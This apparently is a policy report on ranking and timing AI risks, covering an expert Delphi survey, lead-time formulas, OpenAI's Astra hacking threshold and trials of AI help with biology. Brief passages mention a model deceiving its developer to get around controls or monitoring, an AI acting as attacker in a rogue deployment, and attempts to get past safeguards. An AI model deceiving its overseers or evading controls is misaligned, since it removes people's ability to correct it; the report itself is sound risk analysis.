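OpenAI considers other developers' behaviour through what it calls "marginal risk". Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem" because the overall danger depends on many developers. Google DeepMind says its framework will protect society effectively only if other organisations provide similar protection.

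Added risk is a sensible measure for a company judging what its next release will change, but a poor guide for a government deciding which threat deserves new rules, since rules can bind all five companies at once. Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds for this reason. Without them, a company with strict safeguards faces pressure to match a competitor with weak ones.

### What 272 experts said

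Analysts who can't calculate a full ranking can ask experts for one. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasoning and can then revise their answers. The three rounds took place monthly from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

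The survey covered 24 risks, from toxic content to weapons. For each risk in their own area of expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The scale defined each level in ten areas. Three of them looked roughly like this:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities |
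| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

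The scale places intangible harms at the same levels as tangible ones, and some of the resulting equivalences are strange. Election interference sits at the same level as a loss of $1 million or less. A million deaths and a $100 billion loss both count as catastrophic, but at Righetti's value for a life, the deaths would cost $8.75 trillion, about 87 times as much. A $50 billion loss falls between two levels. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across types of harm, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

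The experts answered for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations continue what they already do but add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These are the average probabilities of catastrophe by 2030 for the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval | Pragmatic mitigations |
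|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | 5% to 10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, says that most established risk management frameworks would class a 10% chance over five years as "intolerable".

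The gap between dangerous capabilities and weapons is too small to be meaningful, given the intervals. The five differ even less in average severity, with scores from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5. Competition ties with dangerous capabilities and weapons for the highest average, although the experts gave it a lower chance of catastrophe.

The "false information" category covers AI systems that spread falsehoods inadvertently, such as a chatbot giving wrong medical advice. Deliberate propaganda belongs to a separate category, "disinformation and influence", so the 12.8% is not an estimate for mass persuasion.

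### What the mitigations changed

Pragmatic mitigations lowered the estimates for all 24 risks, but by different amounts. Dangerous capabilities and competition each fell by about 10 percentage points, weapons and cyberattacks by 9, and AI misalignment by 8, to 9%. This may be because the experts thought these risks were easier to reduce, or because the estimates started higher. Saeri and colleagues say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

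The order also changed after mitigation. Environmental harm wasn't among the five most severe risks under business as usual, but with mitigation the experts gave it a 12% chance of catastrophe, the same as dangerous capabilities and weapons. They seem to have expected ordinary policy to do less about it than about other risks. But only 34 people claimed expertise in environmental harm, the fewest for any risk, compared with 120 for dangerous capabilities.

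The falls don't show where money would do the most good. The survey described the mitigations in one sentence, so one expert may have imagined voluntary testing and another a licensing system. It also didn't ask what any particular measure would cost or whether it would work.

### The order when experts named their top concerns

Each expert also chose, from the full list of 24 risks, up to three that concerned them most for the next five years. This time they could choose risks outside their expertise. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralisation with 23.5% and disinformation and influence with 22.1%. Dangerous capabilities and loss of a shared sense of reality were each chosen by 21.6%.

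Deliberate persuasion therefore ranks higher among the top concerns than the severity results would suggest, while competition and inadvertent falsehood drop out of the top five. The largest gap that Saeri and colleagues discuss is for overreliance on AI, which ranked eighth among the top concerns but twentieth by severity.

The experts may have chosen risks that get a lot of attention, or harms that the severity scale measures badly. Election interference counts as minor on that scale, so an expert who considers it a disaster could express that view only by naming it as a top concern. The experts also agreed little, since almost three quarters of them left even the most popular choice off their lists.

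Weapons, cyberattacks and power centralisation are near the top on both measures, so their high positions are the most dependable part of the ranking. OpenAI's categories leave out power centralisation.

### What the overlapping categories hide

This survey doesn't show whether biology or hacking should come first, because its "Weapons and cyberattacks" category combines both with autonomous weapons, nuclear weapons and other explosives. An expert who feared only a pandemic and one who feared only an attack on the power grid could have given the same answer.

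"Dangerous capabilities" is an even broader category. It includes weapons development, persuasion, hacking, AI development and AI systems that spread themselves, so it overlaps with all four groups of threats in this report. Saeri and colleagues separate it from the weapons category by whether the harm requires a human to use AI as a weapon. They accept that the two categories overlap in practice, because an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong to both.

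Because of this overlap, adding 21.5% and 21.0% would overstate the chance of either catastrophe. Combining all the risks as if they were independent could mislead even more. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The experts did not estimate that combined probability, and Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring a high one, because the same events could cause several of the catastrophes.

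### Why forecasting tournaments gave much lower figures

In forecasting tournaments, participants estimate the probabilities of future events and often debate their estimates. Saeri and colleagues report that such tournaments have produced estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. The Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times the top of that range and more than 2,000 times the bottom.

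Much of the gap comes from different definitions of a catastrophe. The threshold was about 800 million deaths in one of the tournaments and one million in the Delphi study. COVID-19, which killed roughly 20 million people by Righetti's count, would easily pass the Delphi threshold but reach only a fortieth of the tournament's.

The definition could explain the whole gap or only part of it, depending on how much rarer deadlier disasters are. As a rough illustration, suppose that disasters ten times as deadly are ten times as rare. A 20% chance of at least a million deaths would then imply a 0.025% chance of at least 800 million, which is within the tournament range. If disasters ten times as deadly are only three times as rare, the same 20% would imply about 0.8%, which is above that range.

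The Delphi threshold was also lower in other ways. A $100 billion loss with no deaths would qualify, and the scale doesn't clearly require that loss to come from one event. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion during pilot testing because some risks were already causing larger losses in a year. Anterola and colleagues calculated losses of $67.9 billion a year for hacking. At that rate, ordinary cybercrime would pass $100 billion within two years.

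Differences between the participants probably explain some of the rest. Saeri and colleagues note that subject experts often give much higher probabilities for extreme events than superforecasters do, and that volunteers for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Even with mitigations, the average chance of catastrophe was at least 5% for every risk, including exposure to toxic content. That seems high for toxic content, and may be partly a result of asking people to spread 100 points over five levels. A few very high answers could also have raised the averages, and the experts disagreed most about the extremes.

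The study reports that its results are within a factor of ten of estimates on forecasting websites. The Metaculus question it cites is about AI causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses, so its death threshold, like the study's, is far lower than the tournament's. Two estimates within a factor of ten of each other can also be as far apart as 2% and 20%.

Different groups of specialists rated different risks, so a more anxious group could push its own subject up the list. If every group exaggerated equally, the order would still be right. A one-in-five estimate is better evidence that specialists take a threat seriously than that the threat has a one-in-five chance of causing a catastrophe.

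### The date of the survey

The study appeared in June 2026, but the experts' last answers date from November 2025. According to Anterola and colleagues, no model released before 2026 had completed a particular 32-step simulated attack on a company's network. Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, completed it in 3 of 10 attempts in an early evaluation and in 6 of 10 in a later one. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The experts might have given a higher figure for weapons and cyberattacks if they had known about these events. That category also includes biology, so a new survey with the same wording wouldn't show how much estimates for hacking alone had changed.

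The five-year period also began in September 2025. By December 2026 it had less than four years left, so the 21% isn't a current forecast for the next five years. A forecast would stay useful for longer if forecasters stated in advance how a particular test result would change it.

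## What makes a threat imminent?

People who call a threat imminent may mean that an attack is about to happen, that an AI model will soon have the ability an attacker needs, or that the last chance to prepare is close.

How soon a defender must act depends on how long the defence takes to prepare, as well as on how soon the attack could come. Suppose that in two years a chatbot will be able to guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, and that a country needs three years to build a network for detecting new outbreaks. The country should have started a year ago, even though the ability doesn't exist yet and nobody is planning an attack. If a bank learns that criminals will use today's models to defraud its customers next week, it still has plenty of time, because it can stop them by changing its payment rules in an afternoon.

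If an attack is near, it is mainly a matter for the police or the emergency services. If only the capability is near, its developer can test more often or delay a release. If the time left to prepare is running out, that is a reason to start work that takes a long time now, even if there is no sign of an attacker.

### Near attacks in California law

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) uses "imminent" for physical danger to people. CalMatters (2025) reported that from January 2026 companies would have to report within 24 hours if they believed a risk posed an imminent threat of death or injury. Under the law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the 24-hour rule applies only when a developer discovers that a "critical safety incident" poses such a threat. The developer must then tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. For other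 critical safety incidents, it has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services.

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve harm that has already happened, such as a death resulting from the theft of a model's weights. In the fourth, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

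A test showing that a new model could help a novice make a virus would not by itself start the 24-hour deadline. Large developers disclose such findings in the report they publish with each new model. They also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of dangers from models they use internally. The narrow rule makes sense for emergencies, because the police can act against an AI agent tampering with a water supply but can do very little about a test score. However, the law doesn't define "imminent", so developers have to judge for themselves how soon an injury must be to qualify.

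### The last window in the law of self-defence

International lawyers have long debated when the last chance to act has come. The UN Charter lets a state defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", and some states, including the UK, believe they may strike first to prevent an imminent attack. Lawyers have generally understood "imminent" to mean close in time. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* describes a growing challenge to that reading in cases involving terrorism or weapons of mass destruction, because waiting could be catastrophic.

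In 2012, Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published principles that made closeness in time only one of several factors in judging whether an attack is imminent. A state would also consider how probable the attack is, whether it belongs to a continuing pattern, how much damage it would do, and whether the state is likely to get another chance to act effectively with less harm to others. Jeremy Wright, then the UK's Attorney General, endorsed much the same factors in January 2017 in *Attorney General's speech at the International Institute for Strategic Studies*.

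Just Security's *The United Kingdom's "Modern Law of Self-Defence"* criticizes Wright for leaving it unclear whether self-defence requires an imminent attack, an immediate need for defensive action, or some combination of the two. Warnings about AI can also leave it unclear whether an attack is imminent, preventive action is needed immediately, or both.

The argument returned in June 2025, when Israel attacked Iran and told the UN Security Council that it had acted in "the last window of opportunity to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons". Israel was describing the last chance to stop Iran from getting a weapon, which is a step before an attack. Opinio Juris' *The "Last Window of Opportunity" Test Is Not the Law* (2025) counted only four of about 194 states in favour of such a test, probably including Israel. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, argued that even this theory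 requires that Iran's leaders had irrevocably committed to launching a nuclear attack once they had the weapon, and that the strikes were the last feasible way to stop it. It found no public evidence for either.

AI developers can reasonably act on weaker evidence, because responding to a false alarm wastes money and time but doesn't start a war. They can build a filter without proof that anyone has decided to attack. But the condition about the last feasible opportunity is useful for AI too. Anyone who says the chance to act is ending should be able to explain what will be harder later, and why.

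In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 others signed an open letter about hacking, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread "in the coming months" and said there was a "limited window" to strengthen defences. The signatories explained that organisations have weaknesses that have built up over years, and that AI can help fix them before attackers have equally capable tools. They didn't estimate how long a hospital or a water company would need, so a reader can't tell whether months are enough.

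OpenAI also has a commercial interest in this message. Earlier that month, its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) combined a similar warning with news about the company's security product. The warning may still be right, but this interest is a reason to ask for the missing estimate.

### The parts of imminence

An attack requires a sufficiently capable model and someone with access to it who is willing to do harm. That person must also overcome any physical obstacles and get past society's defences. Lead time, the time needed to put adequate safeguards or public defences in place, determines how early defenders have to start.

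A model can have a dangerous capability before most people can use it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, announced that the company's Astra model met its "Critical" threshold for hacking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release two days later, but at first only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. Other users would have to get around the safeguards to get that kind of help. When OpenAI tested such attempts, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% matters because an attacker can keep trying until the company notices. Access can also widen suddenly if someone steals the weights or another developer releases an equally capable open model.

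The scarcest requirement for a biological attack may be someone willing to carry it out. Righetti estimated that tens of thousands of people could already make a dangerous virus, but that hardly any of them would want to. In a rogue deployment, the AI itself may be the actor, and it may already have much of the access it needs because it runs on the developer's computers.

Physical obstacles, such as the need for fissile material, can keep an attack from being imminent even when a model can supply much of the technical knowledge. Hacking has few such obstacles, so less time may pass between a new capability and an attack that uses it.

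Karnofsky writes that "No AI risk is only about AI", and gives biology as an example. Strong enough restrictions on DNA synthesis and key materials might keep the danger low even if a model could advise a novice well. A threat can therefore become less imminent even as models improve, if defences improve faster.

One model can also change several of these parts at once, for example by teaching a novice a laboratory technique and suggesting a way around a supplier's checks.

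### The chance that a capability arrives first

If work on safeguards starts today, the chance of being unprepared for a dangerous capability is the probability that *T* is less than *L*, where *T* is the time until the capability arrives and *L* is the lead time for the safeguards.

Calculating it requires an assumption about how arrival times vary. One simple choice is an exponential distribution, in which the capability is equally likely to arrive in any given month if it hasn't arrived already. If the median arrival time is *m*, so that the capability has a 50% chance of arriving by then, the formula is:

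P(*T* < *L*) = 1 − 2^(−*L*/*m*)

Here is an illustration with two invented threats:

| Threat | Median arrival | Lead time | Chance that the capability arrives first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 months | 18 months | 41% |
| B | 12 months | 2 months | 11% |

By this measure, threat A is more urgent than threat B, although its median arrival is a year later. If the capability arrives before the safeguards, the gap without protection is also longer for A, averaging nearly 10 months compared with about one month for B.

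Even so, a team that has to work on one threat at a time shouldn't necessarily start with A. If it spends 18 months on A and then two on B, the chance that B's capability arrives before the team is prepared rises from 11% to 69%. If it starts with B, the chance for A rises only from 41% to 44%. Starting with B is therefore better here, unless being unprepared for A would be more than about 17 times as harmful as being unprepared for B. With two teams, work on both threats should start immediately. In either case, it isn't safe to put off A until its capability looks close.

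The result also depends on the shape of the forecast. An exponential distribution gives A a real chance of arriving in the first few months. If forecasters were sure A would arrive between months 20 and 28, the median forecast could still be 24 months, but 18 months of preparation would always be enough.

Assuming a constant monthly chance may also be wrong for AI. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider it plausible that AI will speed up the research that improves AI. If it does, the monthly chance of a new capability would rise over time. They assume that AI's abilities won't make large jumps as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually. But if those inputs grow very quickly, small improvements could follow one another within weeks.

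Lead time isn't fixed either. Shah and colleagues want their safety measures to be "anytime", meaning that a developer could introduce them quickly if necessary, so they favour methods that fit existing ways of training models. If early work cut the lead time for threat A from 18 months to six, the chance of being unprepared would fall from 41% to 16%, even if the capability arrived no later.

The formula covers only the arrival of a capability. To estimate the chance of an attack before the safeguards are ready, an analyst would also need to estimate how long a willing person would take to get access and overcome the remaining obstacles.

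### Karnofsky's rules for "relatively soon"

Forecasts of when a capability will arrive are often little better than guesses. Karnofsky calls such prediction "a fraught exercise", and his tripwires need only describe abilities that might emerge "relatively soon". He gives no dates but uses three rules to decide which abilities qualify.

He mostly considers abilities that some humans already have. He asks what would happen if an AI had the knowledge and skills of a human expert and many users could run copies of it. He also considers some abilities far beyond any human's, such as finding valuable software flaws much faster, but only if he can quantify the ability and sketch a way to measure it.

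He also imagines the AI as a remote worker that can hold conversations, write code and use the internet, but can't handle equipment or meet a spy in person. He leaves out an ability if another one on the list would give early warning of it, which is partly why AI research stands in for research in general.

These rules keep the list short, but they can leave out a threat that is close. For example, OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for biology includes a model that uses connected laboratory equipment to make a biological threat without human help. If robotic laboratories improved quickly, that threat could be close, but the remote-worker rule could still exclude it.

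Shah and colleagues set a higher limit. They prepare for AI that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of tasks, excluding physical ones as Karnofsky does, and leave new risks from superintelligence for later work. They expect to have to raise the limit because they see no fundamental barrier that would stop AI at the human level.

### Limit evals

Once models do well on easy tests, such as biology questions, their scores are not reassuring, but they aren't clear evidence of danger either. Karnofsky's limit evals, the hardest tests that are practical to run, are meant for this stage.

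For hacking, Karnofsky suggests a test in which people as skilled as the staff of a moderately funded state programme use a model to try to break into organisations that have agreed to take part. Their attacks would be as difficult as those the best programmes have carried out. They would avoid taking sensitive data and report how they got in. If they succeeded, the test would show what the model adds to a realistic team, which a set of questions can't show.

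To test persuasion, an expert campaigner would build the best AI strategy they could. Researchers would then randomly assign volunteers to the AI campaign or to traditional methods, and compare the cost of each changed vote. Testing a model's ability to find software flaws needs a different design, because the ability goes beyond what human experts can do. Vulnerability researchers would get early access to the model, and testers would measure whether those researchers found flaws much faster than before.

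The Nth Country Experiment is a precedent for testing the hard task directly instead of asking people questions about it. The Lawrence Livermore Laboratory challenged physicists with new PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without classified information, to learn how easily other countries could do it.

Limit evals are slow, and the time they take should count as part of the lead time. If a laboratory trial takes four months and a developer releases a new model every two months, the results will describe a model two releases old. Developers therefore still need simpler tests for quick reassurance.

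### Leading and lagging indicators

A leading indicator warns of a danger before it arrives, and a lagging indicator confirms it afterwards. OpenAI uses both in its "Critical" threshold for AI that improves itself. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator is AI bringing about a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its o1 model to o3, which might take four weeks at that pace instead of 20.

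The lagging indicator is more convincing because it measures actual progress, but it comes late. If "several months" means three, OpenAI could go through about three generations of models before the indicator confirmed the change. The leading indicator could come earlier, but people will argue about whether an agent is really superhuman. An agent might also score very well on research tests but barely speed up work in a real laboratory. OpenAI treats either indicator as enough, so it doesn't have to wait for the slower one.

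OpenAI also has a lower "High" threshold for self-improvement, which a model reaches when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Because the safety research and security needed at the "Critical" level will take a long time to prepare, OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on them by the time a model reaches "High". This builds in lead time, though OpenAI doesn't estimate how long a model would take to get from "High" to "Critical".

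An attack is the most obvious lagging indicator of misuse. Shah and colleagues argue that developers must decide how to prevent severe harms before they occur.

### Acting when tests can't rule a capability out

Developers therefore have to prepare for severe risks before they have clear evidence of the capabilities behind them, a problem Shah and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". A developer that acts early may put a lot of work into preparing for a danger that never comes, but waiting for proof may mean starting too late. Shah and colleagues favour preparing even before a risk starts to look likely, and scheduling the work by forecasts of when a model will reach the threshold.

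OpenAI sometimes treats a model as if it had crossed a capability threshold when tests can't rule that out. It gives two reasons for caution about test results. Some tests can show that a model lacks a capability, but a good score on them doesn't prove that it has one. A single round of testing also shows only the minimum a model can do, because users may later find better tools or ways of prompting it.

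On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out "Critical" hacking ability in its model Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that many Astra training and evaluation jobs were still paused while it moved them to more secure systems.

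Further tests confirmed the suspicion. Astra had a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. The company therefore built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate tests led by experts, the model broke through the protections of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold.

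If OpenAI had waited for confirmation, it would have spent those 25 days developing a "Critical" model under weaker controls. This supports acting before confirmation, but one correct alarm doesn't show how many others would be false. The disruption caused by this alarm is also hard to isolate, because OpenAI's two-week training pause was a response to the Hugging Face break-in, which didn't involve Astra.

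### Does this make every threat imminent?

Nobody can prove that a model lacks every dangerous skill, and ruling skills out gets harder as models pass the easy tests. If developers act whenever they can't rule a capability out, they may end up treating every threat as urgent, which doesn't help anyone decide what to do first.

How serious this is depends on how many harmless models the tests can clear. Suppose developers check 100 combinations of a model and a dangerous capability, and the capability is present in 10. Their tests never clear a dangerous case, and they clear 63 of the 90 harmless ones. That leaves 37 alarms, of which 27% are real. If the tests were so easy that they cleared only nine harmless cases, there would be 91 alarms, and only 11% would be real. The developers would have learned almost nothing, since they knew at the start that 10% of the cases were dangerous.

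Harder tests are the best answer to this, which is a strong argument for funding limit evals before developers need them. A developer can also limit which possibilities it takes precautions against. Shah and colleagues do this by prioritizing risks where they can foresee how the necessary capabilities might arise and deferring more speculative ones. Under this approach, failing to rule out that a model is a superhuman manipulator wouldn't be enough on its own to justify precautions.

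The response can also depend on the strength of the evidence and the consequences of being wrong. A developer can add extra monitoring on weak evidence because it is easy to remove after a false alarm, but cancelling a model requires stronger evidence. With Astra, OpenAI paused some work and continued other work under tighter controls. It restarted a large training run on 28 August, once its new requirements were in place.

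Companies still face commercial pressure to interpret unclear results favourably. They also have a reason to choose tests that their models will fail, because a failed test lets them rule out the danger and carry on.

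## How close is an AI-assisted biological attack?

By late 2026, AI models could answer hard practical questions about viruses better than most specialists, and Anthropic believed its best models could give real help to someone making a biological weapon. There was much less evidence that this knowledge lets a novice succeed in a laboratory. A large randomised trial found little benefit, but it tested models from mid-2025.

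### Why biology has led most lists

In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic noted that every safety framework from a leading AI company mentioned biological risk. It gave two reasons for its own focus on biology, even though criminals can use chatbots for many other things. The first is that a virus can spread far beyond the people an attacker first infects, while most other weapons do their damage locally. The second is that laboratory supplies and equipment have become cheaper and easier to get, so preventing an attack now depends more on attackers lacking expertise, which a chatbot can supply.

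In its August 2026 Risk Report, quoted by thezvi, Anthropic estimated that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could imply hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. Defences against a pandemic are also slow. A new vaccine takes months to develop, test and manufacture while the virus keeps spreading, whereas a software company can often release a fix within days of learning about a flaw.

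Severity and weak defences are reasons to prepare, but they don't make an attack likely. Anthropic puts biological attacks "firmly" among low-probability, high-impact scenarios, and says its staff disagree about the size of the risk.

### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic has separate thresholds for two kinds of attacker. A model crosses the threshold for "non-novel" weapons if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and use it. The weapon must have serious potential for catastrophic damage, but it need not be new.

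Anthropic's threshold for "novel" weapons concerns a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities that is trying to make a new weapon. Today such a programme would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace that specialist at every stage from design to use, for a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

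We can't infer much about skilled attackers from evidence about novices, or the reverse. A trial with undergraduates can't show whether a model could replace a world expert, and a model that impresses professors may still leave a beginner confused in the laboratory. A filter that refuses questions about well-known weapons also gives reasonable protection against novices, but a skilled team can present its work as ordinary research, which it may well be, and spend months looking for a way around the filter.

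Anthropic assumes that AI makes little difference to a well-resourced group that wants a known weapon, because the group could already make one. thezvi doesn't accept this, since making a difficult project much easier could still lead more groups to try it.

### Tests of knowledge and planning

The weakest evidence of danger comes from question-and-answer tests. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory problems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model scored higher than 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in the experts' own specialities. Anthropic's models went from below the expert average to well above it within a year. These scores show that a model has useful knowledge, but not whether a novice would ask the right questions or could put the answers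 into practice.

Planning trials test something a little closer to an attack. RAND, an American research institute, published an early one in January 2024. Some participants planned a biological attack using only the internet, while others could also use a chatbot. RAND found no statistically significant difference between their plans. Anthropic considers that result out of date because models improved so much over the next two years. In its own trials, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and biodefence experts marked the plans. Participants who could use Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans contained far fewer critical failures. A plan that looks good to an expert could still fail when the person who wrote it tries to carry it out.

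Zhang and colleagues, mostly from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, ran a larger study of work done on a computer. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets that the experts had attempted.

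The comparison with experts is somewhat unfair because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Some questions and their answers were also available online, though Zhang and colleagues asked participants not to look at them and cut short the set most affected. Neither problem would easily explain a fourfold gap between two groups of novices. The study is good evidence that AI gives novices much better answers, which would matter a great deal if novices mainly lacked answers.

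### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better answers lead to better laboratory work. The study gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt five tasks that together imitate the work of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

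All participants had four hours of training in how to use AI, but none in biology. They had to work out for themselves how to do each task and which supplies to request from a list that included useless ones. The assessors didn't know which group each participant was in.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI made no detectable difference on this measure, which Hong and colleagues had chosen in advance. However, so few people finished that a trial of this size would more often than not have missed even a doubling of the completion rate.

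The other results favour AI slightly. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The clearest gap was on one of the more basic tasks, which 68.8% completed with AI and 55.3% without, and even that could have been chance. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range from 0.74 (a modest hindrance) to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less trust than the main result.

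Participants with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group completed the step than of the group without AI. With more time, some participants with AI might have finished more tasks.

AI may have helped so little because the models weren't good enough. They often gave wrong answers on a task requiring detailed design work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But the participants may also have used the models badly. In the computer-based study, Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices working with them. If poor use was the main problem, AI could help novices more as they get better at using it, even if the models don't improve.

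The trial also gives a rough check on Righetti's estimate of the risk from bioterrorism, which supposed that a future AI would raise novices' success rate by 10 percentage points. (Righetti is one of the trial's senior authors.) Based on how many participants finished, the 95% range for AI's effect on the success rate runs from a decrease of about 10 points to an increase of about 7. The models of mid-2025 therefore probably helped less than he supposed a future AI would, at least for people like the trial's participants with eight weeks to work.

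That conclusion doesn't extend to the models of late 2026. Anthropic was still citing the 1.4-fold estimate in August 2026, when the models in the trial were about a year old and the company had several stronger ones. thezvi also doubts that such a ratio measures the right thing. He expects AI to speed up almost any mental work by roughly that much, and worries more about people who could not have made a weapon at all without it. A ratio of 1.4 could mean that capable people succeed a little more often, or that a few people who otherwise had no chance succeed.

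### Safeguards before proof

Anthropic strengthened its protections before the laboratory results were in. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which included filters for a narrow class of weapons questions and better security for the model's weights. Anthropic called the decision precautionary. Its tests hadn't shown that Opus 4 could help a person with a basic science background develop a weapon, but Anthropic could no longer confidently rule it out.

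OpenAI took the equivalent step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and carry out tasks. It treated the model as "High" in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The trial suggests that models of that generation helped novices only modestly, so these alarms may have been early. But they gave Anthropic a year to develop its filters before it had models that it considered clearly more dangerous. Even that wasn't long enough to make the filters precise before it launched Fable 5.

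Anthropic was also worried about skilled teams. Its 2025 tests had clearly shown that its models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user do dangerous research. It says it can no longer give that assurance for its 2026 models. In its own assessments, Anthropic found that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks.

### Anthropic's ratings in August 2026

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covers events up to 15 July. According to a news item on the trading platform Webull, Anthropic rated the risk from both known and new weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty about new ones. In February, Anthropic had rated the risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible". It later corrected that rating to "low" after learning that its filters had not covered some contractors' traffic for eleven months.

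In February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could not help a well-resourced team make a new weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that by August the company accepted that its models might give such teams significant help. Anthropic still concluded that the models hadn't crossed the threshold for new weapons.

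Anthropic reworded that threshold between the two reports. The old wording covered a model that could "significantly help" people trying to make a new weapon, and the August models might well have met it. The current wording requires a model that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic has a fair reason for the change, because almost any good research tool could significantly help a scientist, and the new wording focuses on the obstacle that matters most. But thezvi worries that it leaves out other ways AI could help. Changing a threshold just as a company's models reach it also makes the threshold less useful as a warning.

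The change had less effect on safeguards than it might have. gentic.news, a site that covers AI, reports that Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to have crossed the threshold for known weapons but not the one for new weapons, but added protections against both anyway. The site argues that a single high threshold makes "not crossed" the default answer when tests are unclear, and that intermediate warning levels would encourage more caution.

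According to thezvi's summary, Anthropic also estimated a 1% to 10% chance that any one threat actor attempts to develop a new weapon, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon or releases it by accident. Multiplying these gives a risk for each actor of 1 in 500 at the high end and 1 in 200,000 at the low end. Anthropic's overall range is 1 in 50 to 1 in 20,000 per decade, ten times higher at both ends, which would fit a world with about ten such actors.

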